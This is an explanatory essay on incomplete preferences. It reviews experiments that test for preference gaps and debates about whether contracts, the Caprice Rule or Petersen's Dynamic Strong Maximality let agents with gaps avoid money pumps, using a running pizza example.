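One way to test for incomplete preferences is to let people postpone a choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked people to choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, using a design set out in Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005). Participants came to two sessions. They could commit to an option in the first and earn a small bonus, or wait until the second to choose. An indifferent person should take the bonus, since either option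 suits her, so the experimenters counted those who gave it up as undecided. They found significant incompleteness, and about the same amount for more and less risky lotteries.

This rules out indifference, but it works only if having a gap is strongly linked to wanting to wait. A person with complete preferences might pay to wait because she expects to know more about her needs next week. A person whose gap will never close gains nothing by waiting and may as well take the bonus.

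Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used two urns instead. Each held 100 balls, coloured red or black, and drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour won €15. Participants knew the mix in the first urn but not in the second. The first urn went through 21 mixes, from all red to all black, changing five balls at a time. For each mix, participants chose an urn or ticked "I am indifferent", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

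Someone who thinks the second urn is as good as a 42% chance should prefer the first urn whenever it offers more than that, and the second whenever it offers less, so she can be indifferent at one step at most. But if she thinks her chance with the second urn could be anywhere from 33% to 47%, her preferences have a gap when the first urn offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and she may leave all three choices to the device. Status quo bias could not explain the device's use, because it was neither the default nor the status quo.

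Fifty-five people, mostly business and economics students at Maastricht, took part. Cettolin and Riedl excluded those who made plainly bad choices at the first or last step, such as refusing a certain win, which left 35. Of these, 48% used the device more than once, usually at neighbouring steps. They report similar results for the full sample. In a second experiment with 50 people, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of those they analysed used the device at most once. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the repeated use in the first experiment.

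In a third experiment, with 53 people, the unknown urn paid €20. The person in the example should now have a gap from 45% to 60%, and participants used the device more at 55% and 60% than before. They also used it slightly more often overall, an average of 2.6 times compared with 2.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Complete preferences could also explain these results, because someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer a coin toss between the urns to choosing either one, as a hedge. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports a further experiment to separate the two explanations. Among people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, a third as a taste for randomising predicts, and the rest in a way that fits both. Around half of all participants had shown the pattern, so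 only about a quarter of the whole group clearly had incomplete preferences.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they didn't know which gamble they preferred. They recruited 639 Americans online and had them compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". Each participant was paid according to what an algorithm predicted she would choose in a question she had not faced. The algorithm estimated her tastes from her other answers but ignored any "I don't know", so she had a reason to give that answer whenever a guess might distort the estimate.

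39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only about 3% of all answers were "don't know". Participants seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. "Don't know" was also more common for gambles whose payoffs were far apart, whereas "exactly the same" was more common for similar ones.

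It is less clear what these answers reveal. To check that people used the option sensibly, Nielsen and Rigotti asked 200 others to compare gambles with some payoffs missing. When one gamble paid either $14 or an unknown amount x, and the other paid either $14 or a different unknown amount y, 36% said they didn't know which to choose. So people do give this answer when they lack information. Some of the 39% may therefore have had a ranking they couldn't work out, rather than no ranking at all, as Dorr and colleagues would suspect.

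The study does help show where gaps come from. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% gave a "don't know" answer, only slightly more than the 36% among the rest. Two further groups of about 150 each knew the exact odds, and 37% of them still answered "don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes matter more than imprecise beliefs, which favours something like the love-and-money model over Bewley's.

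That seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl, whose participants rarely used the random device when they knew the odds, but the two studies count different things. Nielsen and Rigotti counted a participant as having gaps after one "don't know" in 50 comparisons, whereas Cettolin and Riedl looked for repeated use of a device that might give them the worse option. Results vary even more across the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review. In one, about 10% of participants admitted indecision when the experimenter would then choose for them. In another, 87% did when they could mark themselves as unsure but still had to name the point at which their preference switched. These results don't give a single figure for how many people have gaps in their preferences.

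The highest estimate, that 98% of participants had incomplete preferences, is the least convincing. Nielsen and Rigotti had everyone repeat the comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" options, and 14% of the preferences people had stated reversed. The 98% figure assumes that each reversal reveals a hidden gap. But if people reversed 14% of their answers purely by accident, only about one in a thousand would get through 45 comparisons without a reversal, so nearly everyone would count as having a gap anyway. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take inconsistent answers to repeated questions as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Such answers don't show which of the three properties is missing. People reversed their preferences most on the questions where others said "don't know", with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. This is better evidence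 for hidden gaps, but hard questions would produce more mistakes as well as more gaps.

Newer designs try to separate the explanations more directly. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could choose several items from a menu. Anyone who chose the whole menu received a random item from it. An indifferent person loses nothing by this, but someone with a favourite risks not getting it. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, work out which choices under uncertainty are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences, and count choices outside that set as evidence of incomplete preferences. They find many such choices, and conclude that people randomise on purpose because they are indifferent, want to hedge or can't rank the options.

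*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports failures of completeness and transitivity in the same experimental data on choice under uncertainty. This is a problem for the committee as a model of people, because a committee with vetoes can have gaps in its preferences but never loops. One possible answer is that people's preferences also have gaps but no loops, and the loops appear only when people have to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti's results give this some support. Loops turned up in 4% of forced choices, and in 1.7% of strict preferences when people could decline to give one. But 71% of the loops in forced choices involved no comparison that the person had earlier marked "same" or "don't know", so the gaps people admit to cannot explain most of these loops.

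## How can a contract complete the preferences?

The veto rule stops John and David from trading in circles, but it can leave them with a mushroom pizza when both would have preferred pepperoni. Nate Soares raised this kind of problem in a conversation with Wentworth about markets, and Wentworth and Lorell later turned his objection into a general argument.

### Soares's objection

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares's account of the conversation, starts from Wentworth's distinction between being drained of resources and passing up guaranteed gains. A trader can avoid the first and still do the second. Suppose she refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to give a pepper for two mushrooms. Repeating these offers can't make her poorer, but if she had accepted both, she would have one more mushroom. An agent that maximises a utility function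 avoids both kinds of loss. Wentworth thought that competition eliminates only the first kind, and that groups of agents generally suffer from the second.

His example has two traders, Alice and Bob. One trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so neither trade happens. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. Each would end up with one more pepper than they started with, and Bob would have the same number of mushrooms.

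That solution needs a side payment, which John and David can't make if all they have is one shared pizza. Soares's second example needs no side payment. Alice and Bob know that the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain about half a million dollars. They can agree because neither yet knows who will lose the dollar.

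Soares thinks that agents with a good enough decision theory would keep to such an agreement even if nothing forced them to. Wentworth and Lorell instead make the agreement a binding contract. Wentworth accepted the objection, at least for markets of highly intelligent traders, but did not develop it for more than a year. He returned to it when Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that humans could shut down. That design may not last if agents tend to complete their preferences.

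### Two vetoes and a contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David start with a cheese pizza. Someone offers several times to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. John and David apply the veto rule to each offer.

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, because he likes anchovy less. David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, because he likes pepperoni less. Yet the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both friends prefer to mushroom.

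So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They keep their other vetoes, so John can still block a swap from pepperoni back to anchovy. The contract completes their preferences as a pair, so they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both friends gain depends on which offers they can expect. Wentworth and Lorell don't work through any numerical examples, so the ones below are additions to their argument.

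In the first case, the friends receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. That makes nine equally likely sequences. They always accept the first offer, since both like cheese least, and the vetoes matter only for the second. The final pizza then has these probabilities:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
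| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |

The contract changes the outcome in only two of the nine sequences. If mushroom comes first and anchovy second, the friends end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, which lowers John's utility by 1 and raises David's by 2. If anchovy comes first and pepperoni second, they end up with pepperoni instead of anchovy, which lowers David's utility by 1 and raises John's by 2. Each friend's expected utility therefore rises by 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/9, from 19/9 to 20/9.

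Neither friend would make his concession without getting something in return, because it can only hurt him. The contract is worth signing because the concession each friend receives makes up for the one he makes. Overall, the contract moves a probability of 1/9 from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the probability of anchovy unchanged.

### Randomising the contract

The concessions balanced in that case because the offers were equally likely. In the second case, each of the two offers is pepperoni with probability 1/2, mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. John's concession matters when mushroom is offered and then anchovy, which has probability 1/16, and David's matters when anchovy is offered and then pepperoni, which has probability 1/8. So David has to honour his side of the contract twice as often as John.

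If both give up their vetoes completely, John gains 3/16. David gains 2 × 1/16 from John's concession but loses 1 × 1/8 from his own, so he gains nothing overall and has no reason to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. As soon as the friends sign it, a random draw determines which vetoes they give up. Let p be the probability that John gives up his veto, and q the probability that David gives up his. The expected gains are then:

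David: 2p/16 − q/8 = (p − q)/8

John: 2q/8 − p/16 = (4q − p)/16

Suppose that John always gives up his veto, while David tosses a coin and gives up his only if it lands heads. With p = 1 and q = ½, each friend gains 1/16:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Pepperoni | 10/16 | 12/16 | 11/16 |
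| Anchovy | 4/16 | 3/16 | 4/16 |

The coin toss restores anchovy to its original probability. The only difference from the result under the vetoes is again a shift of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, this time of 1/16.

Many other contracts would also benefit both friends. John gains whenever q is more than a quarter of p, and David gains whenever q is less than p, so they might argue about where in this range to settle. But keeping anchovy constant benefits both friends whatever their exact utilities, because the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. If pepperoni were worth only 1.5 to David, for example, giving up both vetoes completely would leave him 1/16 worse off, but the contract with the coin toss would still leave him 1/32 better off.

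This also avoids a difficulty that Wentworth had raised with Soares. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the friends can't settle their disagreements by adding up their utilities. To find a contract that leaves anchovy constant, they only need to know how each of them ranks the toppings and how likely the offers are.

### The general argument

*Why Not Subagents?* extends this reasoning to any finite set of options. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of the other two. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

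The small-improvement test looks for the same pattern. In Chang's example, the two legal careers are A and B, and philosophy is C.

#### An improving contract exists

The first step is to show that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve its results with a suitable contract. Let p now be the probability that the contract makes the agent accept swaps from A to C, and q the probability that it makes the agent accept swaps from C to B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agent ends up with C more often as p rises, and less often as q rises. If p and q are both 0, nothing changes. They then set both to 1 and look at how often the agent ends up with C:

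- If C is now more frequent than it was originally, they keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0, C would be less frequent than it was originally, so at some value in between its frequency is unchanged.
- If C is now less frequent, they keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, C would be more frequent than it was originally, so again there is a value in between that leaves its frequency unchanged.

If the frequency of C is already unchanged when both are 1, as in the first pizza case, no randomisation is necessary.

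This reasoning relies on the intermediate value theorem, according to which a quantity that changes continuously from below some level to above it must equal that level at some point. The frequency of C changes continuously because it is an average over the possible results of the random draw, weighted by their probabilities. When C is as frequent as before, the only change is a shift from A to B, which the agent prefers.

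John and David could also get a third offer, with the three toppings again equally likely each time. If they keep their vetoes, they finish with mushroom in 4 of the 27 possible sequences, pepperoni in 14 and anchovy in 9. If both give up their vetoes, the numbers are 1, 19 and 7. Anchovy becomes less frequent because the friends now have more chances to swap it for pepperoni. Although the offers are equally likely, this contract favors John, who gains 7/27 while David gains only 1/27.

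The second rule therefore applies, with p kept at 1. If only John gives up his veto, the friends finish with anchovy in 13 of the 27 sequences. If David gives his up with probability q, the probability of anchovy is

(13 − 6q)/27

which equals the original 9/27 when q = 2/3. The friends then finish with mushroom with probability 1/27, pepperoni with probability 17/27 and anchovy with probability 9/27, and each of them gains 1/9.

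#### Without strong incompleteness, there is a utility function

In the second step, Wentworth and Lorell show that if an agent's preferences aren't strongly incomplete, any gaps in them fit into a ranking.

Suppose an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, and it has no preference between X and Y or between Y and Z. Then it has no preference between X and Z either, because preferring one to the other would make its preferences strongly incomplete. "No preference" is therefore transitive for this agent, as indifference is, so we can sort the options into classes. The agent has no preference between options in the same class and always has a preference between options in different classes.

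The last step is to show that the classes themselves have an order. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, which is in another class, and let X′ be any other option in X's class. The agent must have some preference between X′ and Y. If it preferred Y to X′, it would also prefer X to X′, which is impossible because they belong to the same class. So it must prefer X′ to Y. The same reasoning applies to every option in Y's class, so the agent prefers every option in X's class to every option in Y's. Numbering the classes from worst to best therefore gives a utility function.

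John and David may end up with preferences like these if David's coin lands tails. They then accept swaps from mushroom to anchovy, but not from anchovy to pepperoni. Their only remaining gap is between anchovy and pepperoni, and no third topping makes it a case of strong incompleteness. We can describe their choices by scoring cheese 0, mushroom 1, anchovy and pepperoni 2, and sausage 3.

Unlike an ordinary utility maximiser, the friends still refuse to swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell consider this difference unimportant, because an agent that needs at least a small incentive to trade also refuses to swap equally good options.

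That is fair for a fixed menu, but the description can stop working when the menu changes. Suppose the restaurant adds a slightly better pepperoni pizza, which both friends prefer to the ordinary one but David still likes less than anchovy. The gap between anchovy and pepperoni makes their preferences strongly incomplete again, and no utility function fits. Since gaps survive at least some improvements, an agent with gaps can avoid strong incompleteness only while those improvements are missing from the menu.

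#### Only complete enough preferences are stable

The final step combines the other two. Strongly incomplete preferences are unstable because the agent can gain from a contract that removes some of the gaps. Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete already have a utility function. Contracts should therefore continue until the agent's preferences are no longer strongly incomplete.

One random draw may not remove every strong incompleteness in a complicated set of preferences. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if some results of the draw leave strong incompleteness, the agent could improve the contract by adding an agreement for those cases. A contract that no other contract improves on must therefore remove strong incompleteness whatever the draw. They don't work out which completion the agent will reach. They say that only a bargaining problem remains if any contract is allowed and the set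 of possible contracts is compact, which guarantees that a best one exists.

They summarise the result as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". The three steps support a weaker claim, because they only make comparisons with an agent that follows the veto rule. Thornley replied that an agent can avoid dominated strategies and keep its preferences incomplete by following his Caprice Rule, which excludes any plan that another available plan beats on some utility function and matches on the rest.

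Most economists believe that real markets have no representative agent. If they are right, and the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* applies to markets, then traders are missing gains that they could share, and someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts. In his comments on *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth suggests that these contracts would probably look like insurance, with two traders committing in advance to trade at something other than the market price. He and Lorell expect the hard part to be designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see, and then selling them.

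### Does the contract miss some gains?

One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that a randomised contract achieves enough. In the reader's example, the agent prefers B to A and has gaps between C and both of them, but it can only swap A for C or C for B. Offers arrive at random times, following a Poisson process, and offers to swap C for B are on average three times as frequent as offers to swap A for C. The agent must accept or refuse each offer immediately.

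To balance the two rates, the reader supposed that the contract always accepts swaps from A to C and accepts swaps from C to B with probability 1/3. This balances the offers, though the number of swaps that happen also depends on what the agent has when each offer arrives. Suppose the agent has A and is offered a swap to C, then a swap from C to B. It will take the first but has only a 1/3 chance of taking the second, so with probability 2/3 it fails to get from A to B, although it prefers B and both swaps were available. The reader concluded that such a contract doesn't meet the argument's requirement of turning the agent into an expected utility maximiser with probability 1.

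Wentworth replied that he never meant the randomised contract to be the best one. It shows that whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, at least one contract improves on them. Every strategy that leaves them strongly incomplete is therefore dominated, but the best contract may complete the preferences in some other way.

The example is also less damaging than it looks, because the agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete even when it gets stuck at C. It then prefers both B and C to A and lacks a preference only between B and C, so the second step of the argument gives it a utility function. But the reader has found a real drawback. If A is mushroom, B pepperoni and C anchovy, then John has exchanged mushroom for anchovy and received nothing in return. The contract was good for him on average, but he would have done better this time without it.

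### What the argument takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell call their argument an intuitive presentation of the main idea and say they hope someone else will make it rigorous. They also identify several of its weak points.

One simplification is that John and David can exchange whatever pizza they have for the new one, so no topping gives them access to better offers than another. If each offer required a particular pizza in exchange, they might want to accept a pizza they like less in order to get a better one later. For example, if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza would be valuable to the friends as something to trade, even if neither likes it much. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing each friend's utilities with a value function, which measures how much utility he can expect in the end if he has a given pizza now. They expect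 most of the argument to still hold after this change.

But these values change over time. A mushroom pizza that the friends hope to exchange for sausage loses value as the evening goes on, and if they learn that fewer vegetarians are coming. So the friends may need a contract that commits them to a policy for what to do at each time, given what they have learned, rather than one that completes a fixed ranking of pizzas.

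Wentworth and Lorell also admit that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. In the first pizza case, suppose the first offer is anchovy. If the friends accept it, David's vetoes will leave them with anchovy, which is worth 1 to John. If John vetoes it, they will trade the cheese for whatever is offered next, which is worth 2 to him on average. If John looked ahead, he would therefore veto the anchovy, even though he prefers it to cheese.

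The combination makes more sense if something other than the agent that trades arranges the contract. Wentworth and Lorell mention a designer who chooses an agent's preferences in advance, as well as evolution and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Any of these might favour more complete preferences in an agent that considers only the next trade. This would help extend the argument to agents without parts that can bargain. The argument would then depend on how the agent got its preferences, and particularly on whether that process rewarded better results over a whole series of trades.

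Another assumption is that the friends agree about how likely each offer is. Suppose there are two offers, and both friends give each a 1/4 chance of being anchovy. John gives mushroom a 1/2 chance and pepperoni 1/4, while David does the reverse. Each expects his own concession to matter more often than the other's. By his own estimate, John gains only if q is greater than p, and David gains only if p is greater than q, so no choice of probabilities suits both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people with different beliefs can also bet or buy insurance, which might restore the gains, but they leave this open.

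The first step of the proof also assumes that some of the relevant offers will come. If the friends know that nobody will offer them mushroom, John's concession is worthless and David has no reason to make his. In the comments, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover options with zero probability.

A larger menu creates another problem. Suppose it includes a caper pizza that both friends like slightly more than anchovy, but that John still likes less than mushroom. Once the contract has taken them from mushroom to anchovy, they will also accept capers, which John would have vetoed if they still had mushroom. The contract therefore changes how often they eat capers, even though it doesn't mention capers. Wentworth and Lorell note that such knock-on effects can occur, and argue that they should generally be good if the friends use value functions. They don't prove this,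 and the simple claim that probability moves only from A to B depends on it.

Wentworth has also questioned how widely the conclusion applies. In the conversation with Soares, he remarked that no argument about clever traders will get the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals over energy. He later wrote that if a mind first develops as a market of weak subagents, it doesn't obviously choose to make them strong enough to make contracts as it becomes more intelligent. He also wasn't convinced that he would want to improve his own mind that way, even if his values do work like such a market.

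## Can planning ahead replace the contract?

Under the veto rule, John and David judge each swap as if it were the last, and their contract makes up for this. If they know which swaps are coming, they could instead work out where each series of swaps would leave them and avoid the bad series. Thornley's objection to *Why Not Subagents?* relies on this kind of planning.

### Two money pumps for completeness

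A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to a dominated result. Two money pumps target gaps. In both, the agent starts with A and can trade it for B. It can then trade B for a worse version of A in the single-souring pump, which Chang suggested in 1997, or for a better version of A in the single-sweetening pump. The agent has a gap between B and each version of A, and it knows from the start which offers will come.

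For John and David, anchovy can be B, with pepperoni and mushroom as the better and worse versions of A. They start with pepperoni in the souring tree and with mushroom in the sweetening tree. The second offer comes only if they accept the first, so each tree has three possible plans:

| Plan | Souring tree (start with pepperoni) | Sweetening tree (start with mushroom) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
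| Accept the first, refuse the second | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Accept both | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

Both trees lead to the same three pizzas, and the friends should avoid mushroom because they both prefer pepperoni to it. If they tossed a coin whenever they had a gap, they could end up with mushroom in either tree.

The veto rule protects them in the souring tree. John likes anchovy less than pepperoni, so he vetoes the first swap and they keep the pepperoni. In the sweetening tree, however, their vetoes leave them with mushroom when two swaps would have gotten them pepperoni. This loss led them to sign a contract.

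The friends' preferences don't force them to finish with mushroom in either tree. Circular preferences are different. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to cheese, cheese to mushroom and mushroom to pepperoni, and has a pepperoni pizza. A dealer makes up to three offers, one at a time, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to pay a cent to keep the pepperoni pizza, the second is to swap it for cheese, and the third is to swap it for mushroom.

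If the agent reached the last offer, it would accept, because it prefers mushroom to pepperoni. It would therefore accept cheese at the second offer, because it prefers cheese to the mushroom pizza it would otherwise get. So at the first offer it pays the cent, because it prefers pepperoni to cheese even when it is a cent poorer. It has paid for a pizza that it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses a tree of this kind to show that an agent with circular preferences can lose money even if it plans ahead. Pumps like this one are called forcing, because the agent's preferences determine its choice at every step. The two pumps for completeness are non-forcing, so the agent could have a rule for the steps its preferences don't determine, and that rule could avoid the loss.

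### The Caprice Rule

Thornley named his rule after a similar one of Brian Weatherson's, for agents that have several probability functions. It has two parts:

- Do not make a series of trades if another available series has a result that is at least as good on each of your utility functions and better on at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.

In the souring tree, the rule forbids accepting both swaps, because the friends would end up with mushroom when they could have kept pepperoni. They may keep the pepperoni, or swap it for anchovy and stop there. In the sweetening tree, the rule forbids refusing the first swap, so the friends must trade the mushroom pizza for anchovy. They may then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni.

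An agent that follows the rule therefore never settles for something worse than an option it has already turned down or could still reach.

The contract helped the friends by moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, they never end up with mushroom in the sweetening tree, so a contract has nothing left to improve there. Their preferences still have gaps, though. If the only choice they ever faced were between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni, they could pick either pizza. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell were wrong to infer utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated strategies.

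Thornley shows that such a rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A, because everything it could get by turning A down would be worse.

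The rule suits a single agent better than it suits two friends. In the sweetening tree, John has to give up mushroom for anchovy, which he likes less, and the rule then allows the pair to stop. So he would want David to promise that they will go on to pepperoni, which would be a contract. Planning can replace a contract only if whoever makes the plan also controls the later choices.

### Petersen's theorems

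In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that a rule much like Thornley's protects an agent with gaps in any finite decision tree. He builds on a rule for single choices called strong maximality, which Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. To apply it, the agent goes through the menu as follows:

1. Strike out every option to which it prefers another option on the menu.
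2. Strike out every remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has struck out.
3. Repeat the second step until no more options drop out.

Equivalently, the agent may choose an option if it doesn't prefer anything on the menu to that option or to any other option linked to it by a chain of indifferences.

The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Bradley thinks this can be reasonable when the preferences are incomplete. He imagines a teacher who knows her students' marks only roughly. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and not clearly worse at English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann's and Carol's likely marks overlap in both subjects, so she doesn't rank them against each other. If there is one prize, Bob drops out because Ann ranks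 above him, and the second step then removes Carol because she ranks equally with Bob. Without that step, Carol could win although Bob could not.

Bradley asks only that preferences be Suzumura consistent: the agent never ranks each option in a series at least as high as the next while strictly preferring the last to the first. Strong maximality leaves at least one option on every finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition. John and David's preferences are transitive, so for them the first step alone determines which options remain.

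Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to plans. At any point in a decision tree, a plan is permissible if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

One plan was more choiceworthy than another if it passed the test at the earlier point and the other did not. Suppose the friends have swapped pepperoni for anchovy in the souring tree. Keeping the anchovy and swapping it for mushroom both meet condition (a), because the friends have a gap between these two pizzas. But at the start, a plan ending with anchovy was strongly maximal and the plan ending with mushroom was not, because the friends could have kept the pepperoni. Condition (b) therefore rules out the swap to mushroom.

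Petersen proves that agents that follow his rule are unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works against it. It is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps don't work either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. These properties correspond to avoiding the two failures that Soares and Wentworth had argued about, being drained of resources and missing guaranteed gains. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, and Petersen calls such an agent invulnerable.

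The theorem on exploitation doesn't require foresight. A forcing pump must lead the agent to a sure loss through trades it strictly prefers to make. The agent would then prefer each thing it received to the one before, but also prefer what it started with to what it ended up with. These strict preferences would form a loop, which can't happen if the agent's preferences are consistent.

The theorem on opportunism requires the agent to look ahead. Suppose the agent knows the whole decision tree and starts on a plan that is permissible at the start. As it moves through the tree, some options drop out and no new ones appear. If it preferred none of the original options to its planned result, it can't prefer any of the remaining ones, so the plan still meets condition (a). The plan also meets condition (b), because it was permissible at the start. A plan that was not permissible at the start now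 fails condition (b), because the original plan is still available and was more choiceworthy. So the agent can reconsider at every step and still end only with results that were permissible at the start.

Petersen extends this result to trees with chance events. A plan then specifies what the agent will do after each event, and each utility function scores the plan by the probability-weighted average utility of its results. If another plan does better after one event and equally well after the others, it was also better at the start. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences don't change and that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

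Other agents reason by backward induction, predicting their choice at the last step and working back from there. Gaps in preferences make this harder. In the sweetening tree, the friends can't predict whether they would choose anchovy or pepperoni at the second step. If they assumed anchovy, they could reasonably keep their mushroom pizza at the first step and so miss the pepperoni.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's solution is to split the problem into two versions. In the version where the friends would keep the anchovy, they first choose between mushroom and anchovy, and either is acceptable. In the version where they would take the pepperoni, they first choose between mushroom and pepperoni, and pick pepperoni. They then compare the solutions to both versions and rule out mushroom because pepperoni is better.

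Splitting is not always enough for preferences that are consistent but not transitive, because backward induction compares only a few options at a time. Petersen proves that splitting is enough when the agent also follows Dynamic Strong Maximality. The proof covers cases in which an event's probability depends on the agent's later plans, such as when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

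### Does the agent need to be resolute?

Gustafsson would object to condition (b) because it takes account of options the agent can no longer reach. His money-pump arguments rely on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, what an agent may rationally choose at some point in a decision tree depends only on the parts it can still reach.

Imagine two pairs of friends with the same preferences as John and David. One pair has just swapped pepperoni for anchovy, and the other had anchovy from the start. Someone now offers both pairs mushroom. If separability holds, the same choices are rational for both, and since they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, either pair may accept. The pair that gave up pepperoni can therefore finish with a dominated result without making an irrational choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that a money pump discredits the structure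 of an agent's preferences, not any single choice.

One way out is to treat "mushroom when we could have kept pepperoni" as a different and worse outcome than plain mushroom. Gustafsson replies that if agents could draw such distinctions without limit, no pattern of choices would ever be irrational. Someone who paid to trade in a circle back to where they started could describe each outcome as new. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. He argues that a rational agent must be indifferent between getting an outcome when a better one was available and getting the same outcome when none was.

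The other way out is resolute choice, which means making a plan and following it at later steps. This has a serious drawback for an agent with circular preferences, because it may have to refuse a swap it prefers. Suppose again that the agent prefers pepperoni to cheese, cheese to mushroom and mushroom to pepperoni. It starts with pepperoni and can swap for mushroom, then for cheese, and then pay a cent to swap back to pepperoni. If it has planned to stop at cheese, it must refuse the last swap even though it would rather pay the cent and have pepperoni.

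Thornley replies that an agent with gaps can stick to its plan without ever acting against what it wants at the time. John and David, as a pair, do not prefer mushroom to anchovy, so when they hold anchovy and refuse mushroom, their plan only settles a choice that their preferences leave open. This answers the most natural complaint about resolute choice.

But it doesn't make the friends' choice consistent with separability, because their refusal still depends on the pepperoni they turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle is severely restrictive because it rules out memory and commitment to a plan. Strictly, an agent that obeys separability can remember its past, but the memory can't affect what it is rational to choose. The principle is most plausible when the agent's preferences settle the choice. When they don't, the agent has to decide some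 other way, and it is hard to see why tossing a coin would be acceptable but following a plan would not.

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley supports Thornley's side with a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. He argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also suggests that the link between an agent's preferences and what it may rationally choose is subtler than people usually assume.

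The disagreement matters less for predicting what capable agents will do. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas the coherence argument is used to predict that advanced agents will have them. To support that prediction, one would need a reason to expect such agents to ignore options they have turned down, even when remembering those options takes little effort and prevents losses.

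### Agents that do not look ahead

The Caprice Rule can't help an agent that considers only the next trade, as Wentworth and Lorell's friends do. Thornley argues that such an agent still has no reason to complete its preferences with a contract. If it can see that swapping mushroom for anchovy leads to pepperoni, it can follow the Caprice Rule instead. If it can't see this, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

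He also doubts that the second agent has followed a dominated strategy in any meaningful sense. It is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Gustafsson similarly holds that a money-pump argument works only if the agent knows in advance what it will be offered, since losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that the agent is irrational.

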